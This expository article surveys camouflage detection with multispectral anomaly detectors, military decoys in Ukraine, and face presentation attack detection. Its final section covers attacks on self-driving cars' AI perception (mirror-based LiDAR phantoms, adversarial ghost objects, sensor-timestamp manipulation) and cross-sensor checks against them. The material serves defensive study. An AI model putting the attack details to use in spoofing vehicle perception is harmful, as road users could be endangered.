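Hupel and Stütz (2022), in *Adopting Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Near Real-Time Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery*, tested whether anomaly detectors designed for hyperspectral images could find camouflage with only a few bands. At the end of May 2021, they flew a drone at 50 metres over the university site in Munich where they later recorded the larger MUDCAD-X dataset. Two cameras recorded the same six bands as in MUDCAD-X, from blue to thermal infrared, and an ordinary colour image, which the researchers counted as a seventh band. The resulting dataset, MUCAD, has 23 samples.

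The researchers placed the targets where they would blend in. They shaped a green tarpaulin like a bush, put a grey one on concrete, and laid an artificial grass mat in tall grass. A flat camouflage net extended the edge of a wood, and a three-dimensional net imitated a tree crown. They threw an artificial hedge over a real bush in the shade, and two people in uniform lay in the shadow of a tree. They included two grey cars as the eighth target type because the cars matched the road in colour but not in heat.

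To align the cameras, the team stitched the photographs from each band into a map of the site, adjusted the maps to match one another, and cut the samples from them. This method works only if nothing in the scene moves. The team did not convert the readings to reflectance. For the tests, it halved the resolution to 256 × 256 pixels per sample, with each pixel 20 centimetres wide. After thresholding, it removed any connected group of fewer than nine marked pixels because it assumed that a target covers at least 0.36 square metres.

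Hupel and Stütz compared five main methods:

- global RX;
- local RX;
- collaborative representation, which tries to reconstruct each pixel as a weighted sum of its neighbours and treats a poor reconstruction as an anomaly;
- attribute filtering, which looks for small areas that are much brighter or darker than their surroundings in many bands;
- local point density, their own method, which measures how many nearby pixels have similar readings.

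They also repeated the tests with three added vegetation indices, which combined near-infrared with blue, green and red edge. For the two RX methods, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) came out as follows:

| Target | Global RX | Local RX | Global RX with indices | Local RX with indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey tarpaulin | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Green tarpaulin | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
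| Artificial grass mat | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Flat net | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Cars | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| People in uniform | below 0.9 | 0.963 | below 0.9 | 0.966 |
| Three-dimensional net | below 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Artificial hedge | below 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.943 | 0.989 |

An AUC below 0.9 counted as a failure to detect the target. Every method detected the tarpaulins and the grass mat, but most performed poorly on the hedge and the three-dimensional net. Local RX was the only method to exceed 0.9 for all eight target types, both with and without the indices. Local point density did better than local RX on the people in uniform, with an AUC of 0.989 without the indices and 0.991 with them.

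The vegetation indices contain no new measurements, but they can still change the result because they are ratios. RX already accounts for every weighted sum of the bands, so adding another sum would contribute nothing. A ratio also largely cancels brightness, which may explain the large gain for the shadowed hedge. The indices lowered some scores too. The grey tarpaulin's fell slightly with both RX methods, and the cars' fell below 0.9 with local point density.

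These figures are somewhat optimistic for the methods with adjustable settings. Hupel and Stütz tried five pairs of window sizes for local RX and reported the best pair for each target. The best windows were 1 and 3 metres wide for the people, but about 8 and 24 metres for the hedge. A scout who does not know what is hidden cannot choose the best sizes in advance. Global RX has no window size to adjust, so part of its deficit comes from the tuning of the other methods.

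The window size also affects speed. On a powerful desktop computer, global RX took 6 milliseconds per sample. Local RX with the original bands took between 43 milliseconds and 3.7 seconds, and collaborative representation took up to 17 minutes. A small drone would need a faster implementation or a smaller window to use local RX on large targets in real time.

### From AUC to false alarms in an image

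A detector with an AUC close to 1 can still produce many false alarms. A MUCAD sample at the tested resolution has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, almost all of them background. A false positive rate of 1 per cent therefore marks about 655 background pixels, or 26 square metres of ground. A target of one square metre covers only 25 pixels, so even if the software marks all of them, fewer than 4 per cent of the marked pixels belong to the target. Removing specks reduces the number of false alarms, but leaves false pixels that form larger groups.

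An average of one false pixel per sample would require a false positive rate of about 0.0015 per cent. AUC is a poor measure of performance at such rates, because the part of the ROC curve below a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent contributes at most 0.001 to the area.

Watson and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing a detector for their drone. In data from a staged scene in Arizona, a more elaborate version of RX had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for global RX with neighbouring bands merged. But the elaborate version found a smaller share of the targets at false positive rates from 0.01 to 10 per cent, and the team chose the simpler method.

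A second measure, intersection over union, shows how well the marked area fits the target. It divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, so a perfect fit gives 1. In Hupel's tests on MUDCAD-X, global RX had an AUC of 0.979 for a dark grey fleece, but an intersection over union of only 0.014 at the chosen threshold. If the marked area included the whole fleece, it was about 70 times as large as the fleece. Local RX did better, with 0.113. For the grey tarpaulin, even global RX reached 0.758.

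Specially designed band combinations can help detectors as well as the eye. On the same dataset, Hupel added an optimised combination of six bands to the original ones and averaged the results of four anomaly detectors. The mean AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.970, and the mean intersection over union rose from 0.203 to 0.266. The score for the flat green net rose from 0.078 to 0.109, although the net was hard to see in the optimised combination alone. The detectors still had the original bands, so adding a combination that suited other targets did not necessarily make the net harder to detect. Results for people in uniform became slightly worse.

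Strauss, Bulatov and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral Anomaly Detection*, retested global RX on MUDCAD-X with a threshold fixed at three times the standard deviation of the scores. They tried 15 combinations of up to three channels, and the best for RX was near-infrared with thermal. With that combination, 13.5 per cent of the pixels the software marked belonged to a target (precision), and it marked 12.1 per cent of all target pixels (recall).

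This poor result is consistent with the high AUCs, which average over all thresholds. RX also had fewer channels in this test than Hupel used, and a different threshold would have changed the balance between precision and recall. Still, the result shows that an operator who uses a standard threshold cannot count on the performance that a high AUC suggests.

### Detectors trained on examples

A neural network trained on labelled images can do much better than RX when the test images resemble the training images. Strauss and colleagues also trained a small version of YOLO, a widely used program that draws boxes around objects, on the MUDCAD-X images. Using near-infrared, greyscale and thermal infrared images, it reached an F1 score of 0.982, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The best F1 for RX was 0.128, but that score counts pixels rather than boxes, so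 the two scores are not directly comparable.

Most of this success did not depend on comparing bands. The network reached an F1 of 0.964 with the ordinary colour image alone, so it could recognise most of the targets from their visible colour, shape or texture. It had also trained on the same kinds of target at the same site, so the test does not show how it would perform on an unfamiliar net in another landscape. The dataset contained only 272 image stacks, and the stated split of 90 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing adds up to 110 per cent.

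Another comparison gave the detectors a simulated thermal image alongside the real one. The simulation used a three-dimensional model of the site to calculate how warm each surface should be without any targets, so a hidden object should appear as a difference between expected and measured heat. But adding the simulated image usually made detection worse. YOLO's F1 fell from 0.972 with the real thermal image alone to 0.882 with both. For RX, some of the false alarms came from poor alignment and from variations in the ground that the model left out.

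Larger datasets may show more clearly what extra bands contribute to trained detectors. *MCOD* (2025) introduced the first large benchmark for camouflaged objects in multispectral images and found that existing detection models performed significantly better with the extra bands. *Seeing the Unseen* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) presented MSFormer, a network that outlines camouflaged objects in such images, and reported better results than existing methods. Unlike RX, which can run on the first image of a new place, these networks need labelled examples.

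### Tests on flying drones

Recent flights have tested anomaly detection while the drone is still in the air. In July 2025, Watson and colleagues flew a hyperspectral camera 40 metres above a grassy area in Memphis. A computer on the drone merged 280 bands into 70, computed global RX scores and sent them to an operator on the ground. The scores arrived about 15 seconds after the camera started recording each block of lines.

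The map of anomalies clearly showed an inflatable tank on the grass and the canopy over the operators. It also showed traffic cones, drainage grates, mismatched paving tiles, and parts of roads and buildings. RX correctly identified these as unusual in a mostly green scene, but a soldier looking for a vehicle would count most of them as false alarms. In recordings from an earlier flight over Texas desert, the method picked out two tanks and most other man-made objects, along with some small plants. The researchers chose one threshold by eye for all these flights, using the same pictures they used to judge the results.

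Search and rescue teams face a similar task, because missing hunters often wear camouflage and leave behind equipment that gives off no heat. For *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Liu, Kyere and colleagues (2026) worked with a volunteer team in Quinhagak, Alaska. In July 2026, they laid out clothing, nets, tarpaulins and other gear on a coastal mudflat and in swamp grass, then flew a drone over both at about 30 metres. Its camera recorded 150 bands from 400 to 1,000 nanometres, with pixels about 2 centimetres wide. The software used a version of RX that updates its background model with every line.

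These tests show how much the last step of the procedure can change the result. On the mudflat, the software kept a cluster of marked pixels only if it contained at least one pixel whose whole neighbourhood, 21 pixels in all, was also marked. The researchers counted an object as found if the remaining marks covered at least 5 per cent of it. Precision here means the share of detections that correspond to real objects, and recall means the share of objects found:

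| Scene | Precision without filter | Precision with filter | Recall without filter | Recall with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudflat | 15% | 56% | 72% | 55% |
| Swamp grass | 76% | 99% | 44% | 29% |

The swamp grass figures are for a smaller neighbourhood of nine pixels. On the mudflat, driftwood and other clutter produced nearly six false detections for every object found, and the filter reduced this to fewer than one. The more uniform swamp grass produced few false detections, and the filter removed a third of the objects the team would otherwise have found. On the mudflat, the nine-pixel filter gave intermediate results, with a precision of 29 per cent and a recall of 68 per cent.

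Liu and colleagues picked the threshold for each scene after seeing the results, and both scenes come from two overcast days. A team in new terrain would have to set its threshold and filter on a trial flight over objects it had placed itself, which should include camouflaged ones. In the Alaskan pictures, the higher thresholds that removed the most false alarms could also suppress camouflaged gear, because its spectrum differed less from the moss and grass around it.

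## Checking decoys and disguised faces

Armies put decoys where the enemy will find them, so a detector that flags anything unusual offers little protection against being fooled. The anomaly map from the Memphis flight clearly showed an inflatable tank, but a real tank on the same grass would probably have stood out too.

### Modelling the target instead of the background

A decoy check needs a positive model of the genuine object, which someone has to build from measurements of real equipment, whereas anomaly detection needs only a model of the background, and every picture supplies examples of that.

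The RX formula still works if μ and Σ are estimated from genuine objects. A high score then means that an object does not match the genuine ones, and a false positive is a real weapon misclassified as a decoy.

Real equipment changes from hour to hour, which makes the model harder to build. Suppose the engine cover of a running tank is 30 °C warmer than its surroundings on average, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. An unheated decoy that is 2 °C warmer scores (28 / 5)², or about 31, and fails clearly. But a real tank that has stood all night may average the same temperature as its surroundings, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. Against that model, the decoy scores only (2 / 3)², or about 0.4. The check has to accept both states, so a cold decoy passes as a cold tank unless other evidence, such as fresh tracks, suggests the engine has just run.

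Extra channels also increase the risk of rejecting real equipment. If each of three channels wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real tanks, and their errors are independent, about 14 per cent of real tanks fail at least one test.

### Painted aircraft, inflatables and heated decoys

The war in Ukraine has produced decoys that imitate anything from a single view to several channels:

| Decoy | What it imitates | What is likely to expose it |
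|---|---|---|
| Painted silhouette | outline and colour from above | missing shadow, a view from the side, radar |
| Plain inflatable | outline, colour, volume and shadow | thermal infrared if the real object would be warm; radar if the fabric contains no metal |
| Decoy with heaters and radar reflectors | the above, plus some heat and a radar echo | heat or echoes in the wrong places, missing sound or radio traffic, behaviour over time |

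Russian forces have painted images of aircraft on the ground at several air bases. The Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi reported in *Russians painting false airplanes at airfields* that they painted white silhouettes at Yeysk in June and had added blue by mid-July to suggest depth. Militarnyi said the trick works only when the satellite is directly overhead, and that a sharp image from any angle reveals the missing details and shadows. Business Insider reported that white silhouettes at the Mozdok and Krymsk bases also cast no shadows, unlike the real aircraft there.

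Sources disagree about how well the painted aircraft fool cameras. The defence news site TWZ says even commercial high-resolution satellite images are good enough to expose them, but Valery Romanenko, a Ukrainian aviation expert quoted by the Kyiv Post, says they are hard to tell from real aircraft in satellite images. The two may have different image resolutions in mind. Both say radar can tell paintings from aircraft, because an aircraft's metal body reflects strongly while flat paint adds almost nothing to the echo from the concrete.

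Observing a site over time can also expose decoys. In April 2024, The Washington Times reported that a British intelligence assessment had identified fighters painted on the ground at Kirovskoe in Crimea and at least 12 other bases. Russian helicopters regularly landed on them, which showed that they were not real aircraft.

An inflatable decoy has volume and casts a shadow, so it passes the tests that expose painted decoys. But its thin skin warms and cools faster than armour plate, and plain fabric reflects radio waves weakly. Euromaidan Press, relaying a report in The Times, said that Russian drones and satellites could now tell traditional inflatables from real equipment. Britain has instead sent Ukraine flat-pack decoys with printed surfaces. Printing improves the visible match but does not by itself add heat or a radar echo. In Ukrainska Pravda's *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons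 to Ukraine to fool Russians* (2025), a Royal Air Force officer explained that Britain had not given many of the real weapons, so the decoys helped make the number at the front look larger.

More elaborate decoys try to supply both. A French defence journal that Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) cites wanted modern mock-ups to match the original's electromagnetic, radar, thermal and acoustic properties as well as its appearance. Several manufacturers advertise some of these features:

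- The Chinese company Gauss claims that its inflatables reproduce thermal and radio-frequency signatures, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Its catalogue also includes hangars that give off heat as if they held equipment.
- The Russian company Rusbal makes decoys that imitate engine heat or soldiers' radio traffic, and reflectors that imitate a radar echo, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*.
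- Viktor Talanov, a designer whom Forces News interviewed for *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, builds a heat source into his inflatables. The article says that this makes them resemble real equipment on radar, but radar does not measure heat, so they would need reflectors as well.

None of these articles compares measurements of a decoy with those of the vehicle it copies. A heater can warm a decoy without matching the heat pattern of a real vehicle's engine, exhaust and wheels. A reflector can return a strong radar echo that lacks the detail of a real vehicle's. Whether an observer notices these differences depends on the resolution of the thermal camera or radar.

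Better evidence that radar imitation works comes from aerial decoys. Russia sends unarmed drones made of foam or wood alongside its armed Shahed drones. Many carry a Luneburg lens, which focuses incoming radio waves and sends them back towards the radar, so that a small drone gives a larger echo. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the swarms. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, said in ABC News' *Operation False Target*, "For us, it's just a point on the radar." The decoy matches the armed drone's speed, direction and altitude, which are what the radar measures. Ihnat told the BBC that some of the drones looked like plywood models made by schoolchildren, so a close camera view could expose them. Without one, the air force treats every drone as a threat, because people could die if it dismissed an armed one.

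### What strikes on decoys reveal

Attackers have repeatedly fired expensive weapons at fakes. Russia fired at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles at dummy HIMARS rocket launchers soon after Ukraine began to use them, according to an August 2022 Washington Post report cited by Ukrainska Pravda. Volunteers told the BBC that their plywood howitzers cost $500 to $600, while the Lancet drones that Russia often uses against them cost about $35,000. One volunteer said that, by his own count, a single dummy had survived at least 14 Lancet hits. More recently, a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*.

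A strike on a decoy shows that it passed the attacker's check, but not which channels the attacker checked. An operator who had only a visible-light camera never tested the decoy's heat or radar echo. Successful decoys also get more publicity than those the enemy recognised and ignored, so a success rate cannot be calculated from these cases.

Sales figures are even weaker evidence of performance. Militarnyi cites a Telegraph finding that Russia had imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods under a customs code that decoy makers use. The code also covers sports and tourism equipment, so the decoys' share is unknown.

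A decoy can delay the enemy even if it fails the check. According to Militarnyi, Ukrainian forces have to verify targets further before they commit scarce precision weapons. A decoy producer told Ukrainska Pravda that careless use of decoys can prompt the enemy to look more thoroughly. Identifying a fake can also be a reason to search nearby. In December 2026, Defense Express described Russian dummy launchers in plain view close to real ones that were much better hidden.

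Automated recognition may change this contest, but there is little public evidence. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, expects a new signature to work briefly, until the enemy trains its software on confirmed examples. He presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal rather than an observation.

### Water in skin

Face recognition tests provide more controlled evidence, because researchers know which faces are fake. In a presentation attack, someone shows a camera a photograph, mask or disguise to interfere with recognition. Some attackers want to pass as another person (impersonation), while others only want to avoid recognition (obfuscation).

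Skin contains a lot of water, which absorbs light strongly near 1.43 micrometres. A real face therefore looks very dark at 1.45 micrometres, while a paper mask stays bright. Screens and many mask materials also lack this signature, even when they reproduce skin's colour well.

Heusch, George and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks*, compared pairs of infrared images using a normalised difference, much like the water index for leaves. If skin reads 0.40 at 1.2 micrometres and 0.10 at 1.45, while paper reads 0.60 and 0.50, the normalised difference is 0.60 for skin and about 0.09 for paper.

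### The HQ-WMCA experiments

Heusch and colleagues recorded a public dataset, HQ-WMCA, with 555 videos of genuine faces from 51 people and 2,349 videos of attacks. The attacks used more than 100 objects or disguises, including printed photographs, tablet screens, mannequins, paper, plastic and silicone masks, decorative glasses, wigs, makeup and removable tattoos. The researchers warmed some masks and mannequins to near body temperature so that they would not be too easy to detect with the thermal camera.

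The five types of image were colour, depth, thermal infrared, near-infrared at four wavelengths, and images from a short-wave infrared (SWIR) camera at seven wavelengths. The SWIR camera recorded from 0.94 to 1.65 micrometres, so four of its seven wavelengths are also in the near-infrared.

Neural networks that used only differences between SWIR images caught every impersonation attack in the test, while rejecting between 0.9 and 2.2 per cent of genuine faces. Disguises were harder. The following shares of disguised faces passed as genuine:

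| Disguise | SWIR network | Colour network |
|---|---|---|
| Tattoo | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Wig | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Makeup | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Glasses | 0.6% | 69.3% |

The short-wave infrared (SWIR) network detected the glasses because their material differs from skin. It missed almost all of the tattoos because they do not show up in SWIR, although they were obvious in colour.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Multi-channel Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection*, George, Geissbühler and Marcel (2022) then tested combinations of channels on the same dataset. They also trained the network repeatedly, each time leaving out one of eight attack types and testing it on that type. Their error rate is the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected, so a system that accepts everything scores 50 per cent. They set each threshold to reject 1 per cent of genuine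 faces in a separate validation set.

| Channels | All attacks, known types | Disguises, known types | Types absent from training, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 4.6% | 14.8% | 21.2% |
| Depth | 26.7% | 48.7% | 36.6% |
| Thermal | 44.9% | 50.0% | 34.9% |
| Near-infrared | 9.7% | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| SWIR | 4.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% |
| Colour and near-infrared | 0.7% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Colour and SWIR | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
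| All five | 0.0% | 2.3% | 9.4% |

Depth and thermal images do little to expose disguises because a person wearing makeup still has the shape and warmth of a real face. Colour and SWIR complement each other much better. Adding the other three channels to that pair raised the average error on unfamiliar attacks from 6.9 to 9.4 per cent. George and colleagues warn that redundant channels can lead a network to fit peculiarities of its training data.

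The average error for unfamiliar attacks also obscures large differences between attack types. With colour and SWIR, the error was at most 1.3 per cent for six of the eight types, but 23.1 per cent for makeup and 27.4 per cent for tattoos. If the network rejected few genuine faces, it must have accepted roughly half of the tattoos. The colour image still showed them, but a network that has never trained on tattoos may treat them as ordinary variation between faces. Training on known fakes therefore does not guarantee a good model of the genuine face, and Maurin's expectation about new decoy signatures rests on the same weakness.

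Water absorption probably explains much of the benefit of SWIR. Combining colour with only the 1.45-micrometre image gave an average error of 6.8 per cent on unfamiliar types, about the same as combining colour with all seven images. Replacing the 1.45-micrometre image with the 0.94-micrometre image from the same camera raised the error to 18.9 per cent.

A cheaper, low-resolution SWIR camera may be enough. The SWIR camera in the study cost about $31,500, compared with $1,300 for the colour camera. When the researchers reduced all images to a tenth of their original width and height, roughly the resolution of a 64 × 64 SWIR sensor, the error for colour and SWIR on known attacks was still only 0.5 per cent. Because these were shrunken versions of existing images, a real low-resolution camera would need its own test.

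The near-perfect scores apply to a selected set of attacks. George and colleagues excluded wigs, one kind of glasses and the lightest makeup, partly because these were hard to distinguish from genuine faces. The test set had paper masks but no flat printed photographs, and its genuine faces came from only 16 people. The team heated masks to challenge the thermal camera, but neither paper describes a mask made to imitate water absorption, so the results do not cover attacks that target that band.

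### Genuine material on a false object

Each added channel gives the imitator another property to reproduce. Paint may be enough to fool an overhead camera, but the builder must add a reflecting structure to fool radar and a heat source to fool a thermal camera. These additions can be simple, though. The BBC describes Russian volunteers who gave dummy soldiers a human-like heat signature by wrapping heating wire around the dummies under their jackets.

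An imitator can also use the real material instead of reproducing it. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ukrainian crews build decoys of Patriot air defence systems from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. A spectral test of a salvaged part would correctly identify military paint or metal, even though the launcher is fake.

A material test has the same limit when it is used on disguised faces. Heusch and colleagues adapted an earlier method that classifies each pixel as skin or not skin and averages the results. It accepted 99.8 per cent of the disguises because most of each face was skin. A check therefore has to test how the materials are arranged as well as what they are, for instance whether the non-skin pixels form a pair of glasses.

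Even the arrangement and behaviour of equipment can mislead an observer. The Patriot crews stay near their decoys and move the fake radar and launchers around as a real unit would. Real Patriot units strictly limit their radio and radar emissions, so an observer cannot assume that a silent launcher is fake.

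## Building a cross-sensor check for AI perception

The tests for leaves and skin rely on known physics, so a designer knows in advance what a genuine reading should look like. A self-driving car's software has no such reference, because real cars come in many colours, pedestrians wear many fabrics, and the neural network that recognises them outputs labels and bounding boxes instead of reflectances.

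However, a genuine object has one position at any moment. If a car is 20 metres ahead, a camera and a LiDAR should both detect something of about the right size in that direction. Geometry can therefore replace the reference spectrum, because it predicts where an object that one sensor finds should appear in another sensor's data. The designer also needs recordings of genuine traffic to show how much disagreement is normal, since real sensors never agree exactly.

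### Aligning two sensors

A second channel is most useful if it covers the same area but works by a different physical process. A patch printed on a shirt changes the visible light that reaches a camera but has almost no effect on the distance a laser measures. Fog can still affect both sensors.

The software then has to find the same object in both recordings. It converts each LiDAR point, p, to the camera's coordinates with a rotation R and a shift t, which engineers measure when they calibrate the vehicle:

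(X, Y, Z) = R · p + t

X is the distance to the right of the camera, Y the distance below it and Z the distance ahead. The point should appear in the image at

u = f · X / Z + u₀ and v = f · Y / Z + v₀

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. To project a LiDAR box, the software applies these formulas to its eight corners and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the results.

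The recordings must also match in time. Cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDARs 10 to 20, so software usually pairs the recordings with the closest timestamps (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*). A spinning LiDAR complicates this matching because it scans different objects at different moments within one turn.

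In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset of difficult traffic scenes, pairing camera frames with laser scans by timestamp alone gave an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.37 between the sensors' views of an object. Matching each object to the camera frame closest to the moment the laser hit it raised the average to 0.46. Even with this matching and no attack on the sensors, only 59 per cent of the objects reached an IoU of 0.5.

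Each sensor also needs its own model. A network that merges camera and LiDAR data before it recognises anything produces a single result, so there are no separate results to compare.

### Comparing a camera box with a LiDAR box

Suppose the LiDAR model finds a car crossing the road 20 metres ahead. The car is 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If we consider only the side facing the camera, the projected box is 4.5 × 1,000 / 20 = 225 pixels wide and 75 pixels high. The camera model draws a box of the same size, but 15 pixels further right and 5 pixels lower.

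The two boxes share 210 × 70 = 14,700 pixels. Together they cover 2 × 16,875 − 14,700 = 19,050 pixels, so the IoU is 0.77, which passes a common threshold of 0.5.

If the camera frame is a tenth of a second late and the car is moving right at 10 metres per second, the car has moved a metre, or 50 pixels, and the horizontal offset grows to 65 pixels. The IoU falls to 11,200 / 22,550, just under 0.5, so a genuine car fails the test.

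Small objects fail the overlap check more easily. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall covers only 25 × 85 pixels at the same distance. The original offset of 15 and 5 pixels, which hardly mattered for the car, gives an IoU of 0.23. A designer can set separate thresholds for objects of different sizes, or check the distance in metres between the two positions.

IoU also gives little information about distance, since a small object nearby can fill the same box as a large one further away. If an attacker fakes an object at the same position in both sensors, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes, the boxes will overlap as they would for a real object.

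### Which claims a second sensor can check

Overlap is only one of the things that should agree. The main comparisons are these:

| Claim | Possible channels | What should agree | Honest reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | camera, LiDAR, radar | each finds something in the same place | darkness, glass, another object in the way |
| Position | camera, LiDAR | the boxes overlap after projection | poor calibration, delay |
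| Class | camera, LiDAR | the labels are compatible | too few laser points on a distant object |
| Depth | camera, LiDAR, radar | the distances are similar | errors in the distance estimated from an image |
| Temperature | camera, thermal camera | a person or running engine differs from the background | a parked car, a hot day |
| Motion | successive frames, radar | the speed fits the object and its earlier positions | sudden braking, confusion between two objects |

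Some perception outputs cannot be checked against a different type of sensor. LiDAR can test whether there is an obstacle on the road, but it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red or green. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes the camera as the only sensor that can see the colour of a traffic light or read a sign. If an attack makes the camera model classify a red light as green, LiDAR may still confirm the light's position, but it cannot verify the colour. A second camera could repeat the reading, or the traffic light could transmit its state by radio. Before choosing sensors, a designer should list the outputs that affect how the car drives and identify which depend on a single sensor.

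A second sensor may also be able to support a detection but not refute it. A warm, person-shaped patch in a thermal image supports the camera's detection of a pedestrian, but the lack of a warm patch is only weak evidence against the detection of a concrete block, which may be as cold as the road.

### Turning disagreement into a score

When two detections seem to show the same object, the software can adapt the RX score to compare them. It divides each difference between their measurements by that difference's standard deviation on genuine objects, then squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the camera model puts a car at 25 metres and the LiDAR model puts it at 20. If the difference between them usually averages zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres, depth contributes (5 / 2)² = 6.25. A speed difference of 1 metre per second, with a standard deviation of 1, adds 1. If the two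 differences are independent and normally distributed, about 2.7 per cent of genuine cars score above the total of 7.25.

When one sensor finds nothing, there is no difference to square. The designer can instead estimate the probability m that this sensor would miss a real object like the one the other sensor detected, and add −2 ln m to the score. If the LiDAR model misses 1 per cent of real cars at 20 metres, a camera detection there with no LiDAR match adds 9.2. If the model misses 40 per cent at a much greater distance, the same mismatch adds only 1.8. The value of m should change with the conditions, since a camera misses more objects at night.

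Chen and his colleagues score a whole image at once. Two detections match if their IoU exceeds 0.5 and they have the same label. If the two models find N₁ and N₂ objects and K of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of K / N₁ and K / N₂, which simplifies to

C = 2K / (N₁ + N₂)

The formula was applied to two models that read the same camera image, but it works for any two channels. If a camera model finds five objects, a LiDAR model finds four, and three match, C is (2 × 3) / (5 + 4), or 0.67.

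A score for the whole image can hide a single dangerous error. If LiDAR finds 20 objects and the camera finds all of them except a pedestrian, C is still 38 / 39, or 0.97. A check meant to protect pedestrians should therefore also be able to raise an alarm over one object.

### Separate sensors: mirrors and a thermal camera

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, assuming the pulse travelled in a straight line. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to break that assumption. If a pulse reflects off a mirror 5 metres away, hits a surface 3 metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the LiDAR records a point 8 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also hide a real object by deflecting pulses towards the ground, so the scan shows clear road.

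The researchers tested both effects outdoors on a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The software labelled the phantom object a car with 65 per cent confidence when they used four mirror panels and 74 per cent when they used six. When the car drove itself at 8 kilometres per hour, it stopped for the phantom. In the hiding test, a traffic cone disappeared from the car's map of occupied space.

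A small thermal camera contradicted the LiDAR in both cases. The spot where the LiDAR showed a car was the same temperature as the ground around it. In the hiding test, the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle on the warmer road.

Yahia and colleagues present these thermal results as example images and report no detection rate or false positive rate for the thermal check. They tested only in clear, dry weather. They also did not test against an adaptive attacker, who might add the missing heat, as some decoy makers already do.

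The image of the phantom is weaker evidence than Yahia and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the lack of a heat source confirms that the object is not physical, but a car parked overnight may also match the road's temperature. They acknowledge that hot weather can remove the contrast between real objects and their surroundings. A uniform thermal image is therefore a reason to doubt a LiDAR detection, but not enough to declare the road clear. The cool rectangle is more useful because it shows that something is there, although a puddle might look similar.

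The team also proposed, but did not build, a monitor that would flag a LiDAR object with no counterpart in the ordinary camera image. It would have to allow for mismatches that occur without an attack. In low light, a camera can miss a real obstacle that LiDAR detects clearly, and a reflective road sign can show up clearly on camera but return few usable laser points. The researchers point out that a mirror phantom looks much like these mismatches, so a car programmed to be cautious may brake for it anyway.

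### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

A car can also compare its cameras with one another, or compare each image with the one before. According to *ADoPT* (2023), a paper on detecting fake LiDAR objects, an earlier method called PercepGuard tested whether an object's movement fitted its label. If an attack makes the software label a car as a person, the "person" still moves like a car. *ADoPT* also warns that detection software may lose small objects such as pedestrians before such a check can compare them. Its own method works on the raw laser points instead.

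Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, combined the two comparisons. Their detector takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at two successive moments. One part of the network compares the cameras and another compares the moments. The network then labels the current images as normal or as one of three attacks:

- blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser;
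- ghost objects, which small changes to the pixels make a model detect;
- coloured stripes, which electromagnetic interference can produce.

The team simulated all three attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the worst case, the attacks reduced a driving system's score by 99 per cent. The team trained the detector on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, including 1,780 normal ones. It identified every attack and raised no false alarms.

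Zero false positives in 1,780 normal samples does not guarantee a low false alarm rate on the road. If the samples were independent, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that rate would produce a false alarm roughly every 30 seconds.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from comparing channels. Some samples paired an attacked earlier frame with a clean current one, and the correct label was "normal" even though the frames disagreed. In others, the attack affected both frames. The network must therefore have learned to recognise traces of the attacks, such as blur and stripes, as well as any disagreement they caused. CyberDet, an existing detector designed for image classification, reached 98.1 per cent accuracy on the same test.

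A detector that recognises particular traces may miss new attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried anomaly detection without training it on the attacks. It separated the blurred images from normal ones, but did no better than chance on the ghost objects. They did not test an attacker who knew about their detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but leave the question for later work.

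### Timing between sensors

An attacker can also create a conflict between sensors without faking any measurement. In the attack that Shahriar and colleagues call DejaVu, an intruder in a car's internal network changes clocks or timestamps so that the software combines a new camera image with an old LiDAR scan. In tests on recorded data, delaying LiDAR by one frame reduced a standard accuracy score for detecting cars by up to 88.5 per cent. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced a score for tracking cars by 73 per cent.

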